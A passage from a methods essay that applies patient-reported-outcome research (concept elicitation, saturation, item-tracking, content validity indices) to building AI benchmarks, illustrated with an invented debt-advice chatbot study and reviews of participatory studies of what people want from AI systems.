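Chest pain, which many doctors would consider the most alarming symptom on the list, is one of the three codes that did not appear in the first group, even though the study has reached saturation by the usual reading. In FDA's own illustration, which has four focus groups of six patients each, one of the seven symptoms is mentioned by only one patient, in the third group. Without that patient, the table would have omitted the symptom and looked just as complete.

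Neither FDA nor the task force gives a fixed number of interviews. The number needed depends on how complex the concept is and how much the participants differ, and FDA said in 2009 that interview quality and patient diversity matter more than the number of interviews. Researchers who want a figure often cite a 2006 experiment by Guest, Bunce and Johnson, who analysed 60 interviews with women in two West African countries and found that saturation occurred within the first 12. This is good evidence about common themes in one set of interviews, but it doesn't show that 12 interviews are enough for a different question or a more varied population.

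Saturation also depends on how finely the analysts code. Analysts who put every complaint about collectors under "calls" will stop finding new codes sooner than analysts who separate calls at work, calls at night and calls that a child answers. Two teams could therefore read the same transcripts and disagree about whether to stop interviewing.

### The arithmetic of missed concerns

A simple calculation shows how much a small study can miss. Suppose a share p of the population would raise a certain concern if interviewed. The chance that one randomly chosen person does not raise it is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent interviews all miss it is

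(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.10 and n = 20, the chance of missing a concern is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The table gives this chance for several shares and sample sizes, and the number of interviews needed for a 95% chance of hearing the concern at least once.

| Share who would raise it | 12 interviews | 20 interviews | 50 interviews | 300 interviews | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 29 |
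| 5% | 54% | 36% | 8% | under 0.1% | 59 |
| 1% | 89% | 82% | 61% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 74% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a single concern. If each of ten concerns would be raised by 5% of people, independently of the others, 20 interviews will miss between three and four of them on average. The chance of hearing all ten is about 1%.

A run of interviews with nothing new is also weaker evidence than it may seem that no concerns are missing. If 10% of people would raise a concern, five interviews in a row will miss it 59% of the time. *Factors Influencing Adoption of Large Language Models in Health Care* reports saturation after about 25 of 30 interviews, half of them with health care professionals. The last five or so interviews would probably have brought up nothing new even if several less common concerns had still been missing. A concern specific to the professionals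 could have come up in only 15 interviews, and if 10% of professionals would raise it, the chance of missing it was 21%.

The real odds may be worse. In the formula, p is the share of people who would *raise* the concern, not the share who have it. If 10% of people in debt have borrowed from an illegal lender and half of them would hide it from an interviewer, p is 5%. The formula also assumes that the interviews are independent. Twenty people recruited from one branch of one charity are likely to resemble each other, so they provide less information than 20 people drawn from the whole population.

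A team can reduce its chance of missing a concern without adding interviews by reserving places for the people likely to raise it. Suppose 10% of people in debt have trouble reading, half of them would say that they couldn't follow the reply, and nobody else would. Only 5% of people in debt would then raise the concern, so a team that interviews 20 of them at random has a 36% chance of missing it. If the team instead reserves five of the 20 places for people who have trouble reading, that chance falls to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. This is the best argument for FDA's emphasis on diversity over numbers. However, the team has to know in advance which groups to look for, and it should not then use the raw counts to estimate how common a concern is.

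### Rare harms and a worldwide user base

A drug developer can sometimes leave a rare complaint out of a symptom questionnaire with little loss, because the questionnaire has to show how trial patients are doing overall. When a new concept appears late in a study, Patrick and colleagues leave it to scientific judgement whether the concept is minor, unrelated or an outlier, meaning a relevant but unusual case. Developers who claim that their benchmark measures harmlessness can justify excluding far fewer outliers.

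Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and its advice leads one in 10,000 of them, or 10,000 people, to lose their home. Twenty interviews with random users would have a 99.8% chance of missing the problem, and the team would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance of hearing about it at least once. Concept elicitation with an ordinary sample is therefore the wrong tool for finding this harm. The team should look for the people harmed, through eviction advice services, complaints and the case files of debt charities. The team would learn far more about the harm from ten interviews with people who lost a home after following a chatbot's advice than from 1,000 with average users. It can then include the harm in the benchmark because it is severe, even though these interviews don't show how common it is.

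When a benchmark has users worldwide, saturation in one population is not evidence about another. People in debt in England may stop raising new concerns after 40 interviews, while the first interview in a country without free debt advice or similar protection from eviction could produce several. Patrick and colleagues recommend considering languages and cultures from the start, and suggest that developers might work in two or more languages at once if the concept varies a lot between countries. Benchmark developers can justify their claim either by sampling separately in each place or by limiting it to the places sampled. The debt team has kept its job manageable by limiting its claim to adults in England.

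### What changes when the subject is an AI system

A psoriasis questionnaire covers one disease, but a general-purpose chatbot may help the same person with a debt letter, a child's homework and a rash. If a benchmark of general helpfulness covered 30 uses and each needed 20 interviews, it would need 600 interviews. Concerns from one use might also make little sense in another. For example, someone in debt may want a single first step, while someone learning algebra may not want to be given the next step at all. Teams therefore have a practical reason to build narrower benchmarks, or at least to say which uses their interviews covered.

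Recruiting, interviewing and coding can easily take months, and by the end the developer may have replaced the model that participants described. The team could therefore separate codes about people's situations from codes about the product. "I can't open letters when I'm frightened" will probably be true whichever chatbot the charity chooses, while "It kept forgetting what I'd told it about my rent" may be out of date by the next release. Concerns about people's situations are a sounder basis for a benchmark that has to last. The team should still keep complaints about products, with the version and date, and check whether they apply to newer systems.

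People also may not know what the system could have done for them. Patients can notice pain without special knowledge, but someone who gets a courteous, readable reply about arrears may not realize that it left out a useful option. In England, for example, a debt adviser can arrange a "breathing space" that stops most creditors from taking enforcement action for up to 60 days. A participant who has never heard of it will not complain that the chatbot didn't mention it.

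The interviewer can partly make up for this. After the open questions, participants could read two or three different replies to the same message and say what they would do with each. Anything they raise then counts as prompted. The debt team could interview debt advisers separately to find out what the replies omit. Patrick and colleagues also advise against asking patients what caused their symptoms, since someone with several illnesses may have no way of telling. For the same reason, the debt team should ask what participants did after reading the reply, not whether the chatbot's advice reduced their arrears.

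Users may also be wrong about how a system works. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 15 university students about being interviewed by an AI system. One student thought such systems mostly follow a script, though the one in the study generated most of what it said. Zhang and colleagues distinguish mistaken beliefs that better information could correct from objections that would remain, such as the feeling that an organisation doesn't care if it sends a machine. The debt team should make the same distinction. A person who fears that the chatbot will report them to their landlord has a real concern about privacy, even if the chatbot can't do that.

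### Interviews conducted by AI

An AI interviewer can question thousands of people and so pick up concerns that small samples miss. *AI interviewers can't connect with people the way human researchers can* (Tech Xplore, 2026) reports that Anthropic used one to collect responses from nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. A random sample of that size would have a 99.97% chance of including someone with a concern that only one in 10,000 people would raise. But a larger sample still leaves out people who never take part. For example, someone whose phone has been cut off for non-payment is unlikely to answer a chatbot's questions about debt.

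The best direct comparison with human interviewers is small. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned university students to a text interview led by an AI system or by a person, and analysed 41 of the interviews. The interviews covered a time when the student needed help and got it, and a time when they needed help and did not ask, which suits the debt example well. The AI interviewer asked 31 questions on average and the human interviewers 14, in sessions of similar median length. The AI interviewer collected about 65% more text in total. Answers to it were shorter on average, at 112 characters against 150, but that difference was not statistically significant.

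Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, averaging 3.6 for the AI interviews and 3.8 for the human ones. The study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points, so it does not show that the two were equally good. Participants could also press a button to skip a question. Five of the 20 people interviewed by the AI did so, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 people interviewed by a human did. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, or they may have been tired of its follow-ups. An interview may miss a concern when someone skips the question that would have brought it out.

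Both sides of the comparison could have been stronger. The human interviewers were trained but not experts, and they worked by typing, without tone of voice or facial expression. The AI interviewer ran on a small open model that was already old by 2026. Guven and colleagues conclude that AI interviewers suit large studies that would otherwise rely on briefly trained assistants, and that expert interviewers are still better where a team can afford them.

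An AI interviewer can ask many questions without probing deeply. Zhang and colleagues coded 428 turns by a voice interviewer built on a 2025 OpenAI model, and only 21 (4.9%) asked for an example or more detail. The interviewer was instructed to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns with a question contained two or more, and participants often answered only the first. The weak probing may be largely due to the interviewer's design. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used an ordinary model with a light prompt to see what a researcher would get without much engineering. Guven and colleagues used a separate component to generate follow-ups, and their system often kept probing up to the limit they had set.

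In an earlier study, *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) had chatbots question 399 employees of a technology company about AI alignment. The answers were clear and relevant but rarely gave the person's motives or a personal example. The models are long out of date, so the result doesn't show what current ones can do. But benchmarks still need answers with more depth, because nobody could write a test case from "Fairness is important", even though it is a clear and relevant answer.

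People tend to under-report on subjects such as money, according to research that *Disclose with Care* (2026) reviews, and they might find it easier to tell a machine. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human one on sensitive topics, including personal finances. Five of Zhang and colleagues' 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was judging them. Some also made less effort, and one said they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper". So an AI interviewer may help people admit that they borrowed from an illegal lender, but get less detail about what happened. None of these studies checked people's answers against what had actually happened, so they don't show that people who felt more comfortable were more truthful. People can also reveal too much. *Disclose with Care*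 found a mismatch between how much private information people thought they had disclosed to an interview chatbot and how much their answers contained.

It also matters who finishes the interview. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,039 people in Germany to AI-led interviews about migration but could analyse only 571. Much of the loss came from a fault in linking records, which is easy to fix, but some people dropped out, especially those who had to use voice. People who finished rated the interview well, yet many said they would prefer an ordinary survey next time. In the typed interviews, answers grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. If the people who drop out have less time, worse phones or more trouble typing, a debt study would lose many of the participants it most needs.

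An AI interviewer can also influence the answers. Zhang and colleagues' system sometimes endorsed a participant's opinion, for instance by adding that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes". The task force's rules require human interviewers to stay neutral for this reason. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI interviews on political topics produced much richer answers than surveys but also seemed to polarise opinions slightly. The researchers attributed the polarisation to participants explaining their reasons, so a human interviewer might have the same effect.

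An AI interviewer can also behave differently when its underlying model changes. When Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 shortly before their study, the interviewer drifted off topic and asked too many follow-ups, so they went back to GPT-4o, the model they had tested their prompts on. Guven and colleagues point out that companies can update commercial models without notice, so different versions of a model may interview participants in the same study. They recommend running an open model on the researchers' own computers, which also keeps confidential interviews away from outside companies.

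Outcome researchers have barely begun to test AI interviewers in medicine. *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes* argues that trained AI interviewers could clarify what patients mean in large samples, which is too expensive with human interviewers. But the test Byrom (2026) describes in *Administering in-trial interviews using an AI chatbot* was a role play with only one mock participant.

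The debt benchmark would benefit from using both human and AI interviewers. Suppose 5% of people would tell a skilled human interviewer about a certain concern, but only half as many would tell an AI system. Twenty human interviews would miss the concern 36% of the time, whereas 300 AI interviews would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. The AI interviews would therefore be much more likely to reveal the concern, but they might produce only a sentence or two about it, so a human interviewer should then talk at length with several of the people who raised it. The team would also have to keep some human interviews with people recruited in person, through advice centres and food banks, because no number of AI interviews would reveal a concern that people never tell an AI system.

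## What people have said when asked about AI systems

Before recruiting anyone, the debt team could check what people have already told other researchers. Since late 2022, researchers have asked people about AI systems in workshops, focus groups, votes, surveys and tens of thousands of interviews. None of the main studies asked people in debt about debt advice, and each did only part of what outcome researchers call concept elicitation. The results still give a fair idea of what people raise when they get the chance, and how much their answers depend on how they are asked.

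### A published definition, tested in workshops

Nguyen and colleagues came closest to medical practice. They started from Corvi and colleagues' definition of erasure, which was written for measuring harmful AI output. Roughly, erasure is speech that disempowers a social group by treating people as more alike than they are, and so strengthens a harmful social hierarchy. The definition comes with 12 patterns of speech, such as confusing two groups, denying that a group exists or playing down its suffering.

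Twenty-three adults each attended one of six two-hour workshops in New York, which had six activities:

1. Participants wrote down examples from their own lives, before anyone had used the word "erasure".
2. They proposed their own definitions of the word.
3. They made up examples of speech that erases a group.
4. They labelled prepared statements as erasure, as harmful but not erasure, or as not harmful, and discussed their reasons.
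5. They read and annotated the published definition and its 12 patterns.
6. They discussed longer scenarios involving AI systems, including who might be harmed and how.

The researchers held back the definition for the same reason that medical interviewers avoid leading questions. They transcribed the sessions and coded the transcripts but do not report checking for saturation. Even 23 independent interviews would have a 31% chance of missing a concern that 5% of people would raise, and workshop participants are not independent because they hear one another.

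Participants mostly agreed with the definition. Their own examples matched six of the 12 patterns. One participant had said he was Taiwanese and was told he was Chinese. Nobody volunteered examples of the other six, such as threatening to exclude a group, though participants generally accepted them when shown the list. Their acceptance is weaker evidence, since Nguyen and colleagues found that people who were shown the definition tended to say it looked reasonable.

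Participants disagreed about what counts as erasure. They often labelled "No straight people are allowed here" harmful but not erasure, because it targets a dominant group. They did not count a women-only event as erasure, but changed their minds when the event notice told trans women to make their own spaces. Some wanted to know who was speaking before they judged a statement, which is a problem when the speaker is a chatbot.

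Participants also found gaps. Some objected to people failing to credit a culture for what it created, such as a company selling mahjong as its own invention. Others objected to labels such as "conspiracy theorist" that let people dismiss someone without listening. One participant said that a single love story about a man and a woman isn't erasure, but that a system making the same assumption a hundred times is.

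Most benchmarks would miss the harm in the love-story example, because they score one reply at a time and the harm appears only across many. The debt benchmark has this weakness too. If a chatbot recommends the same commercial debt company in all 200 replies, each reply may look reasonable, and the team would notice the pattern only if it also scored the replies as a set.

The sample was narrow. Seventeen of the 23 participants were aged 25 to 34, about half used AI professionally, and the group leaned politically liberal. Nguyen and colleagues did not build a measuring instrument, so nobody knows yet whether the participants' changes would alter any system's score.

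### Rating, voting and describing

Most other studies asked people to rate replies or vote on principles. Readers can easily mistake these ratings and votes for descriptions of what matters to people. Suppose the debt team shows a tenant the chatbot's eleven-step plan. She rates it 90 out of 100 because it is thorough, and she votes for the principle "The AI should give complete answers". But when the team asks what she did the last time she got a reply like that, she says she felt sick and shut the laptop.

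She can be sincere in all three answers. When she rates a reply, she compares it with whatever else she has seen, and her vote shows that she accepts a sentence somebody else wrote. The team learns something it had not thought to ask about only from her description.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected stated preferences and ratings of model replies from the same people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. Participants first described in their own words how an AI model should behave, then rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Most then talked to several of 21 models, rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and explained why they had preferred one.

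Most participants agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about whether a model's alignment with their values matters (average 54). But their earlier ratings were only weakly correlated with the reasons they gave for preferring particular replies. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may partly explain this. One likely cause is that the researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so participants who wanted a full plan had none to choose.

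A benchmark team can't use stated preferences and ratings interchangeably. PRISM included open questions, unlike most rating studies, but had no interviewer to ask what someone meant by "professional". Participants' written feedback on a conversation averaged 29 words.

### Focus groups on prepared dialogues

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) let people explain their views in more depth. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the Google DeepMind researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, two each for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. A language model generated dialogues from themes supplied by experts on hateful speech, and the researchers picked dialogues that seemed neither harmless nor plainly toxic. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were, discussed them and rated them again.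 Two of the researchers then turned the comments into 38 rules.

One of the dialogues resembles debt advice. A user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship and mentions five years' work as a software engineer, and the chatbot says flatly that this rules them out. Participants thought the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion. One said it should have said it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could, and another worried that such replies discourage people from higher education. A debt chatbot that wrongly tells someone they don't qualify for breathing space could do similar damage, because the person may never ask an adviser.

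Bergman and colleagues compared their rules with the rules developers had published for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of each set that falls under six of their ten categories. A rule can fall under more than one category.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | Focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
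| Honest | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |

The number of rules in a category depends on how finely the researchers split the comments, and dialogues about prejudice were always likely to produce rules about impartiality, so we can't conclude from the counts that participants cared less about harm than developers did. Participants in nearly all the communities also wanted the chatbot to show more humility by sounding less certain on complex subjects and not assuming things about the user.

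The study by Bergman and colleagues included only a little open elicitation. In the first of each pair of sessions, the moderator asked participants what was missing from the themes, and the researchers used the answers to choose dialogues for the second session. Participants did not write the rules or talk to the chatbot themselves, and the researchers expect the rules to have gaps.

Later work has given communities a larger role. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes Samiksha, a method for building benchmarks for healthcare chatbots. Community members contribute to the test data, and the evaluation criteria draw on their perspectives and those of domain experts.

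### Votes on risks and rules

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans what mattered most to them in making AI safe. Participants saw two statements at a time, chose the more important one and could add their own (Collective Intelligence Project, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). After moderation, the survey had 136 statements, 92 written by the organisation's staff and 44 by participants.

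Participants had written all five of the top-ranked statements, which would happen about 0.3% of the time if authorship made no difference. This doesn't establish that the staff had missed what people cared about most, because some of the five were very broad. One said only that AI should be used to help people and not hurt them, which would rank above almost any specific statement. The top statement, which is more informative, combined a wish for people to understand AI systems with a worry about relying too much on something they don't understand. In a follow-up discussion, one participant compared this with the way satellite navigation has stopped people memorising routes.

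The Collective Intelligence Project recommended that companies create evaluations for overreliance. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the findings and respond. Its forum page *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* said the pilot would inform model evaluations and release criteria.

Later in 2023 the same organisation worked with Anthropic on an experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024). A constitution here is a list of written principles that a developer uses to train a model. The organisers invited 1,002 US adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

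To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues first sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. They then scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated chances that a random member of each group would agree with it:

score(s) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the public constitution, a cut-off that gave it as many separate ideas as Anthropic's own. The score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74 and is included, while one that 95% of one group and 60% of the other agree with scores 0.57 and is left out. This rule stops a majority from imposing its principles on a minority, but it also lets either group keep out something the other badly needs. An outcome researcher, by contrast, would keep a concern that matters greatly to one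 group of patients even if the rest had never noticed it.

Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and requests that a constitution couldn't bring about, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. Removing such requests was sensible for training a model but would be wrong for a benchmark. People in debt need to know whether a chatbot quotes last year's rules, even if its developer can't easily fix the problem.

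The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, and helpfulness and harmlessness. The tests already existed, and participants had no part in designing them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed the constitution, so the experiment doesn't show that participants got what they asked for.

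### Cases from users, standards from journalists

Two studies asked people for material that could go straight into a benchmark. In one, *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) asked 712 people in 23 countries for their real conversations with AI systems. The resulting User Reported Scenarios dataset contains 1,846 cases, 269 of them requests for advice. A team inventing its own test messages would struggle to match that variety.

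The users supplied the cases, but the researchers decided what counted as a good answer. They defined six purposes, such as factual questions and leisure, and gave GPT-4, the judge, five criteria for each. Participants could propose other purposes, but nobody made a valid proposal. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the list is comprehensive, but people filling in a ten-minute form have little reason to invent a category if one of the six fits well enough.

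The benchmark's scores correlated at 0.95 with users' reported experience, which is good evidence that the scores follow overall satisfaction. However, a concern that every system handles equally badly would hardly affect the correlation. Wang and colleagues also kept only the opening question from each conversation, so they lost later messages in which a user might have shown what the first reply lacked, for example by writing "I can't afford that".

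*Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (Li, Hagar and colleagues, 2025) reports a day-long discussion of evaluation criteria with 23 people from journalism and related work. They discussed six uses of AI, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, which the researchers deliberately left undefined. Participants wanted different things from "accuracy" depending on where the output would go, and some thought a tool used only inside the newsroom could be less accurate than one that serves readers. They cared about length and engagement in summaries for the public, and about bias and sources in summaries for reporters.

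Many participants doubted that one fixed benchmark could serve the whole industry. They preferred a method that each newsroom could adapt, which they called a cookbook. The researchers built a prototype with three worked examples, in which users can change the prompts and the models tested.

The workshop had real discussion, but the researchers did not record it because they wanted participants to speak without worrying about their employers' disclosure policies. The analysis relied on trained note-takers and participants' own sticky notes. The organisers began with a presentation on existing benchmarks, which may have influenced what participants said. No readers were invited, although they bear the consequences of a wrong summary, so when some participants suggested that accuracy might matter less to people who get local news from social media, they were making a proxy report.

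### What people volunteer and what they tick

Anthropic has since moved from votes to interviews. It first tried its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals, then in December 2025 invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed. Saffron Huang, first author of the constitution paper, led the larger study, *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). Participants answered open questions and follow-ups, and Claude sorted the answers.

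Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible, they talked about cooking with their mother or leaving work in time to see their children. A vote on "AI should make people more productive" would have recorded only the first answer.

When asked how AI might develop in ways contrary to what they valued, 27% of people mentioned unreliability, including invented facts and sources, 12% thought AI was too restricted, and 11% thought it was too agreeable. People raised 2.3 concerns each on average. Of those who discussed unreliability anywhere in the interview, 79% had experienced it themselves, compared with 46% of those who discussed losing the ability to think for themselves. First-hand experience is more useful to a benchmark team because someone who has been misled by a chatbot can say what they asked and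 what it told them.

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans that the polling company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Respondents, who included people who don't use AI, chose from a list of 20 possible harms. The results look very different from those of the interviews.

| Concern | Claude users worldwide, open question | Americans, from a list | Americans who use AI at work daily, from a list |
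|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses (interviews: jobs and the economy) | 22% | 64% | 54% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 16% | 56% | 46% |
| Misinformation | 14% | 52% | not reported |

Part of the gap arises because the survey included Americans who don't use AI, and they worry more. But even the daily users in the survey were more than twice as likely as the interviewees to report the first two concerns. The most likely reason is that people usually report a concern more often when asked about it than when they have to bring it up themselves.

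### The concerns set beside the usual qualities

Many developers judge AI replies by whether they are helpful, honest and harmless. *Desired behaviors*, a study of ethics in machine learning, traces these criteria to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers chose them because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what "we want" from an aligned AI, with "we" referring to developers. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the criteria with small changes.

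The concerns people raised fit these qualities to very different degrees.

| What people raised | Nearest quality | What could go wrong in scoring single replies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts and invented sources | Honesty | Little, if the grader checks them |
| Sounding too sure, or assuming things about the user | Honesty | A confident guess that happens to be right gets full marks |
| Agreeing too readily | Helpfulness or honesty | A rater may enjoy being agreed with |
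| Refusing too much | Helpfulness | A refusal may earn marks for harmlessness |
| Growing dependent or losing skills | Harmlessness | The harm develops over months of use |
| The same assumption in reply after reply | Harmlessness | No single reply shows the pattern |
| Job losses and weak regulation | None | Neither is a property of a reply |

The three words are broad enough to cover most of the list, so the bigger problem is tests that look at only one reply. Overreliance ranked first in the 2023 vote, and similar worries ranked second in the 2025 survey, but these tests can at best detect warning signs, such as a chatbot discouraging the user from checking its answer.

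Job losses were the most common fear in the survey, but leaving them out does not make a benchmark of helpfulness incomplete, because they are not part of helpfulness. A developer that claims without qualification that its system is "harmless" has less justification for leaving them out.

### Whom the samples can speak for

The survey is large enough to have a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, and it supports claims about what American internet users aged 16 and over thought of the listed harms in late 2025. But a sample that represents the public can include very few of the people affected by a particular use of AI. If 1% of adults had acted on a chatbot's advice about a missed payment, a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include about ten of them, and the results would not show what happened to them unless someone asked them about it.

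Several of the studies also selected for people who get on well with AI. Huang and colleagues screened out anyone with no familiarity with generative AI, because their pilot had produced poor data without the filter. The 81,000 interviews were with active users of Claude, and an Anthropic model asked the questions. Anthropic offered the interview only on its consumer plans, so someone who used Claude only through a debt charity's website, as the debt benchmark's users will, would not have been invited.

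Geography also limits these claims. The two votes, the focus groups, the erasure workshops, the journalism study and the survey all took place in the United States. PRISM covered many more countries, but only through crowdworkers who spoke English. Anthropic interviewed people worldwide and found that their worries varied by region. People in North America worried more than average about governance (18%, compared with 15% worldwide). People in East Asia worried less than average about governance and more than average about declining mental skills.

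The debt team can best use these studies as a source of probes for the later part of each interview. After the open questions, the interviewer could ask whether a reply ever sounded too sure of itself, assumed something untrue about the person's situation, or discouraged them from asking for help. If people in debt have already raised one of these problems unprompted, the team can be fairly confident that it applies to them.

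## Turning what people say into test items and scoring criteria

After its interviews, the debt team has transcripts and a dictionary of codes, but it can't score a chatbot with either. Outcome researchers turn codes into a questionnaire by sorting them into a framework, choosing which concepts to measure and writing questions about those concepts. A benchmark team has more to write, because each concept needs both a message to send to the chatbot and a criterion for judging the reply.

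### Choosing which concepts to measure

Before the interviews, the team drew up a conceptual framework with two parts, "knowing what to pay first" and "knowing whom to contact". Suppose the interviews instead support three domains, or groups of related concepts: being able to face the reply, knowing the first step, and coping when a step fails. "Too much at once" and "words I don't know" then both belong to the first domain.

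Developers don't have to include every concept that patients report. Patrick and colleagues advise them to compare the interviews with expert opinion and published studies. The case for including a concept is stronger when more patients report it. A symptom that 90% of patients report may be more closely tied to the disease than one that 2% report. There is no universal cutoff, so each developer has to choose a criterion that suits the measure's purpose. A single percentage can also hide differences within the population. People with ulcerative colitis who are severely depressed may consider depression an important part of the disease, while people with milder symptoms may not.

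The debt team could include a concept if a quarter of participants raise it unprompted, if half of those who are ill or have trouble reading do so, or if even one person says they lost a home or a job because of it. These thresholds are arbitrary, so the team should set them before counting the codes and publish them with the results. This rule would include the collector's calls but exclude courtesy, which only one participant raised unprompted.

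### Writing the test case and the criterion

The ISPOR task force gives sample criteria for checking a new question. Among other things, the question should capture the intended concept, cover only one concept, use patients' own expressions and leave room for the score to change with treatment. For example, clinicians may want to measure dyspnoea, but patients talk about "shortness of breath" or "trouble breathing", so the question should use those words.

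The messages a benchmark sends to the chatbot should use people's own language. "What are my rights regarding creditor contact at my place of employment?" sounds like a researcher wrote it. Someone who told the interviewer "they ring me at work" is more likely to type "card people keep ringing my job can they do that", and the chatbot may answer the two messages quite differently. The chatbot also needs any earlier turns of the conversation, and the grader needs to know the writer's circumstances.

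The rubric line is harder to write because it has to replace a feeling with something a grader can observe. For the participant who said "I felt sick and shut the laptop", the criterion "The reply starts with one step that the writer can take today" is closer to what they described than "The reply is under 150 words". A 140-word reply can still list eight tasks, and a developer could shorten replies without making them any easier to face.

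Two of the task force's criteria need adjusting for a benchmark. A question should be relevant to everyone in the target population, since every patient answers it. A test case represents one person's situation, so the whole set of cases has to represent the population. Suppose a debt charity's records show that 5% of enquiries concern bailiffs. A proportional sample of 200 messages would include only ten of these. If one chatbot handles 90% of bailiff enquiries well and another handles 70%, the better one would score no higher on those ten messages about 19% of the time. With 40 messages, that chance falls below 2%. The team could therefore write 40 and still give them their proper share of the total:

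overall score = 0.05 × (average on bailiff messages) + 0.95 × (average on all other messages).

The charity's records leave out people who never contacted it, so the team should also check its list of situations against the interviews.

The other adjustment concerns criteria that every chatbot passes. In *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics automatically, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) recommend excluding basic criteria that any existing model would pass. This makes sense for ranking chatbots, because a criterion they all pass cannot change the order. But suppose participants worry about illegal lenders, and no current chatbot recommends one. If the team deletes the criterion for this, the benchmark no longer covers the worry and would not detect a later version that did recommend one. The team could keep such criteria and report them separately from the ranking.

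### Linking each item to what someone said

Outcome researchers use an item-tracking matrix to record each question's history and purpose, the quotations it is based on and the reasons for every change. The matrix below is a shortened, invented example for the debt benchmark.

| Concept and unprompted mentions | What a participant said | Test case | Rubric line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much at once (9 of 20) | "It gave me this huge list, and I felt sick and shut the laptop." | The writer owes rent, council tax and two card debts, and asks "where do i even start". | The reply starts with one step that the writer can take today. |
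| Collector's calls (11 of 20) | "They ring me at work. My manager's started asking." | "card people keep ringing my job can they do that" | The reply explains how to ask the company to stop calling the workplace. |
| Words I don't know (3 of 20, all with trouble reading) | "I had to get my daughter to read it, so then she knew." | A short message, with spelling mistakes, about a letter from the court. | The first step contains no unexplained legal or financial terms. |
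| Being refused (2 of 20, one of whom lost her home) | "I rang like it told me to and they said no. Then I was stuck." | None | None |

The fourth concept meets the team's rule for inclusion, but no item covers it. All 200 messages open a conversation, so none tests whether the chatbot can help someone whose first attempt has failed. The team would have to write cases in which the chatbot has already suggested a call and the writer reports that the company refused. It would also have to revise its concept of interest, which covers only the first reply. If the team doesn't have the resources to write these cases, it can publish the matrix with the row still empty and limit its claim to first replies.

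Readers can also use the matrix to find rubric lines that have no quotation. Such a line is the team's own guess unless the matrix names an expert source for it. For example, the original debt rubric gave a point for mentioning free debt advice. If no participant raised it, the matrix should name debt advisers as the source.

### What relevance ratings can and cannot show

Once the team has drafted its items, it can ask people to rate how relevant each one is, typically on a four-point scale. The item-level content validity index is the share of raters who choose one of the top two points, "quite relevant" or "highly relevant". *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007) treats an index of 0.78 or higher as evidence of good content validity, but acknowledges that the index does not account for chance agreement. For example, three raters who each tossed a coin would all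 call an item relevant one time in eight. The paper therefore converts the index into a modified kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

Lawshe's content validity ratio is stricter, because it asks whether an item is essential. If n_e of N raters say that it is, the ratio is

CVR = (n_e − N/2) / (N/2),

as *Calculating CVR* sets out. The ratio runs from −1, when nobody calls the item essential, to +1, when everybody does. If 18 of 24 people in debt call a rubric line essential, it is (18 − 12) / 12 = 0.5.

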